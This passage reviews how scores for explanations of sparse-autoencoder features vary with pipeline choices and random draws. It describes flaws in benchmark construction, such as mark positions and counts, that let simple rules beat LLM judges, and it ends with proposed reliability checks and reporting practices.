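The paper's main claim is that pipeline choices account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE does. To test this, the researchers also scored two other SAE designs for each subject model and estimated how much each factor contributed to the variance. For simulation in Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 percent, the corpus for 38, the explainer for 5, the wording for 4 and the SAE design for 2. The largest share for SAE design was 15 percent, for detection in Apertus. (The text of the paper gives somewhat different figures from its table, such as 59 percent for the draw, so the shares are approximate.)

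These shares leave out the differences between features and divide up only the remaining variation, so they do not show how much of a score reflects the feature. They also depend on which options the team included. Web text and computer code are very different, while the three SAE designs are all reasonable ways to do the same job. Adding a badly trained SAE would have raised the share for SAE design, and replacing the code with another web corpus would probably have lowered the share for the corpus.

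The claim also weighs four pipeline choices together against one factor, the SAE design, so the pipeline would account for 80 percent even if all five mattered equally. However, the corpus alone outweighed the SAE design on every score in both models, so the result doesn't depend on adding the four choices together. The pipeline's share is probably too low, because the researchers kept the judge fixed, and the comparison of judges on FADE's ratings showed that changing the judge can also move scores.

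People usually compare SAE designs by their average scores. Random errors in individual features largely cancel out in an average, so even large errors don't necessarily prevent a fair comparison. A more serious problem is that the result can depend on the scoring method. For Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.60 for a design called Matryoshka and 0.76 for a standard SAE. This gap is 0.44 standard deviations, which would be about three times the standard error even with only 100 features per SAE, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the two designs were almost equal on fuzzing, and Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection, so the simulation gap does not show that the standard SAE is generally more interpretable.

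The published averages support the claim more strongly than the variance shares do. When the team compared SAE designs for Apertus, its main SAE averaged 0.70 on detection, and the other two averaged 0.62. In the experiment on explainers, the same SAE averaged 0.62 on detection, even though the corpus, explainer and judge were the same. Its simulation average also rose from 0.51 to 0.67, close to the 0.68 and 0.64 of the other designs. The two experiments presumably sampled or filtered features differently, but the team doesn't describe the difference. The main SAE's scores changed between experiments by about as much as the designs had appeared to differ.

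This is a good reason not to compare averages from separate papers. Comparing SAEs within one study is safer if the researchers select features and texts the same way for every SAE, because a shift that affects all the SAEs equally cancels out.

### Noise or a real difference between domains?

A score can change with the corpus and still be reliable, because a description can fit a feature's behavior in one kind of text and miss it in another. One Pythia feature appeared to respond to infections on the Pile, where its description mentioned bacteria, and to computer viruses on GitHub code. Both descriptions scored well on simulation, and both could be correct.

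Other cases are harder to explain this way. One Apertus feature received four different descriptions: headings, the physical properties of objects, statements attributed to people, and assembly code. These have little in common, yet their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. The feature may respond to something broad that none of the descriptions captured, or the test may have been too easy to expose their errors.

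*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that noise must account for much of the variation, because scores were inconsistent even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The paper's text gives a lift of 0.68 for the Pile and C4 in both subject models, but in its results table, 0.68 is Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora, and the average for Apertus is 0.97. This makes the evidence less clear, because the figure may not be specific to the Pile and C4.

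The corpora were also small, at 320,000 tokens each, compared with 138 million in FADE's test set. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired on the Pile, 115 did so on fewer than ten texts. Only 190 features fired on all four corpora. The study did not include a second sample of the Pile, whose results might have differed from the first sample's as much as C4's did. Without that control, we can't separate the effect of changing the corpus from the effect of using new texts.

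Repeating the draws within each corpus would help separate a real difference between corpora from noise, because the noise should average out as the number of draws grows. Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.27 from draw to draw, about what simulation showed here. With five draws from each of two corpora, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.17, so only a gap of about 0.34 or more would be distinguishable from noise. With 25 draws from each, a gap of about 0.15 would be enough.

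### Answering without the description

Noise makes scores vary, and a flaw in the test's design can make them consistently misleading. Chen looked for rules that could answer the test questions without using the feature's description.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that don't, with some tokens marked in each. An activating text is usually a 17-token window centered on the token with the strongest activation, and that token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating texts, the software seldom marks the center token.

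A rule can therefore output "yes" when the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 random features and 1,001 stored test runs. The language models that served as judges averaged 0.838, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. The marks on activating texts follow from the stored activations, but the positions of the marks on the other texts depend on a random seed in the code. If those positions were completely random, the rule's balanced accuracy would be 0.880. Its average would still be higher than the judges', but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

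Counting the marks gives a more robust rule. In activating texts, the software marks only the more strongly activated tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other texts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in a typical activating text, 3.6 on average. A rule that checks only whether a text has the larger number of marks scores 0.969, regardless of the seed.

Similar flaws appear in other pipelines. In 27 runs of newer Neuronpedia tests on 12 Gemma-2-2B features, the texts are longer and the strongest token can be anywhere. The center rule scores only 0.552, but counting marks scores 0.981, while the judges score 0.794. Delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, always marks the same position in texts that don't activate the feature, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi used the same random seed to choose examples for the explainer and for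 the test, so 10 of each feature's 50 activating test texts had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

SAEBench avoids the problem with marks by giving its judge unmarked texts. Its activating texts are also usually centered on the token where the feature activates most strongly, but that position doesn't help a judge that must give one answer for the whole text.

OpenAI's simulation data has a different flaw. For each neuron, the published files list the five texts with the highest activations before the random ones. A rule that predicts high activation on every token of the first five texts, and none on the rest, had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see this order, but the result shows that knowing which texts are active can be enough to outscore it, without any ability to find the right tokens.

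Chen separates these two abilities by splitting the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part comes from telling tokens apart within a text, and the second from telling texts apart. r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activations after subtracting each text's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between the predicted and true averages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a predictor gives every token in a text the same value, the first part is zero and the score can't exceed η, which averaged 0.288 in OpenAI's data.

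With GPT-4's average values, the formula gives roughly 0.13 for the first part and 0.02 for the second. Most of GPT-4's score therefore seems to come from finding tokens within texts, though a higher score was possible without doing this.

### Did the judges use these shortcuts?

A shortcut affects a score only if the judge uses it. The judges had no feedback on their answers, so they would have had to guess that a mark in the center meant "yes". Chen checked the few texts from the first 50 features where this rule gave the wrong answer. Each of three judges correctly accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts without a mark in the center and rejected all 5 inactive texts with one. This suggests that they did not follow the rule, but 16 texts per judge are too few to exclude a small effect.

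The evidence on counting marks is less clear. The judges did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The judges may have noticed the number of marks, or both the judges and the rule may do better on features that fire on only a few tokens.

Chen then tested whether Neuronpedia's stored texts changed which features ranked highest. The judge, a commercial model called Jev that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, rated 49 features by simulation on the stored texts and on ordinary web text cut at random points. The average score was 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. The difference in average score can't be attributed to centering alone, because the new texts were also longer and more of them were random.

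This result does not rule out a change in the rankings, because the test could miss a moderate effect. In trials with artificial rankings, it first detected harm when the position of the strongest token made up about 60 percent of the mix. A related test of which description was best for each feature was also inconclusive. The same description was best on the stored and new texts for 36 of 49 features. But the best description differed between two halves of the same set for 25 to 31 percent of features, about as often as it differed between the two sets. Ten texts per feature were too few to choose between descriptions, which is consistent with the problems in the repeated draws.

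Shortcuts are a bigger problem when researchers train a judge on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts and feature descriptions to predict which tokens activate a feature, and its average correlation on new features was 0.526. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, so most of the correlation came from how the texts were built and from general patterns in the activations. On the randomly cut texts, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

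### Removing the shortcuts

Cutting texts at random points prevents a token's position from revealing where the feature activates. On such texts, a rule that predicts activation only at the center has an average correlation of 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen afterward, reaches only 0.015. Joining several of the stored texts into longer passages does not remove the positional clue, because the tokens with the strongest activation are still at the center of each piece. A rule given the locations of the pieces scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

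Researchers who cut new texts also have to recompute the activations correctly. GPT-2 small represents the first token of any text in an unusual way, and the SAE was trained on texts that start with a special marker. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when Chen included this marker and 0.08 when Chen left it out.

For fuzzing, the marks on inactive texts should follow the same pattern as those on activating texts. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

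(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in how often any set of mark patterns occurs in the two groups. If the patterns are equally common in both, TV is 0 and the limit is 0.5, the same as guessing. Taking the marks for each inactive text from a random activating text of the same length would achieve this. Chen derived this method but did not test it. Boggust and colleagues already do something close to it when they copy the marks from activating passages onto random ones.

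### Checks to run and report

The simplest check for noise is to repeat the test with new random texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends treating scores with caution if the ICC between draws is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The lift threshold is lenient, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6.

The ICC can be low even when scores are stable. If every feature scored between 0.90 and 0.92, the ICC could be near zero because the features would barely differ from each other. Reporting how much a typical feature's score changes from draw to draw would make such cases obvious. For comparing SAEs, the change in each SAE's average is more relevant.

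Averaging over several draws makes scores more reliable. If one draw has an ICC of R and the errors are independent, the average of m draws has a reliability of

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

If a single draw has an ICC of 0.12, averaging 8 draws would raise it above 0.5, and averaging 22 would raise it to 0.75. Using more texts in each draw should have much the same effect. At FADE's price for the judge, 22 full repetitions would cost less than $100 per thousand features, though rerunning the subject model each time would add to that.

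Another way to check whether a score depends on the description is to give the judge a description of a different feature. On the randomly cut texts, this reduced Jev's average correlation from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions. In a detection test, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504, almost exactly chance. Under SAEBench's scoring, a judge with the wrong description would probably answer "no" to nearly everything and still score about 71 percent, so the result of this check needs to be compared with that baseline.

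The other check is to report how well the best rule that ignores the description scores on the same texts. Chen argues that a score counts as evidence for a description only if it beats every such rule and falls to that level or lower when the descriptions are swapped. The two checks can give different results. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing data, a judge might well do badly with swapped descriptions, which would show that it uses them, and still score lower than a rule that counts marks. Researchers also need to choose the rules before looking at the results, because if they try enough rules, one will eventually do well by chance.

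For the written report, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a short checklist:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of draws, with a warning if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the lift

The list leaves out the judge and its exact prompt, which other researchers would need to repeat a test. It also omits how long the texts are, where they are cut, and how the software places any marks. Publishing each test item exactly as it was sent to the judge would cover most of these details. If Neuronpedia had stored the marked tokens with the answers, nobody would have needed to reconstruct the marks from old code.
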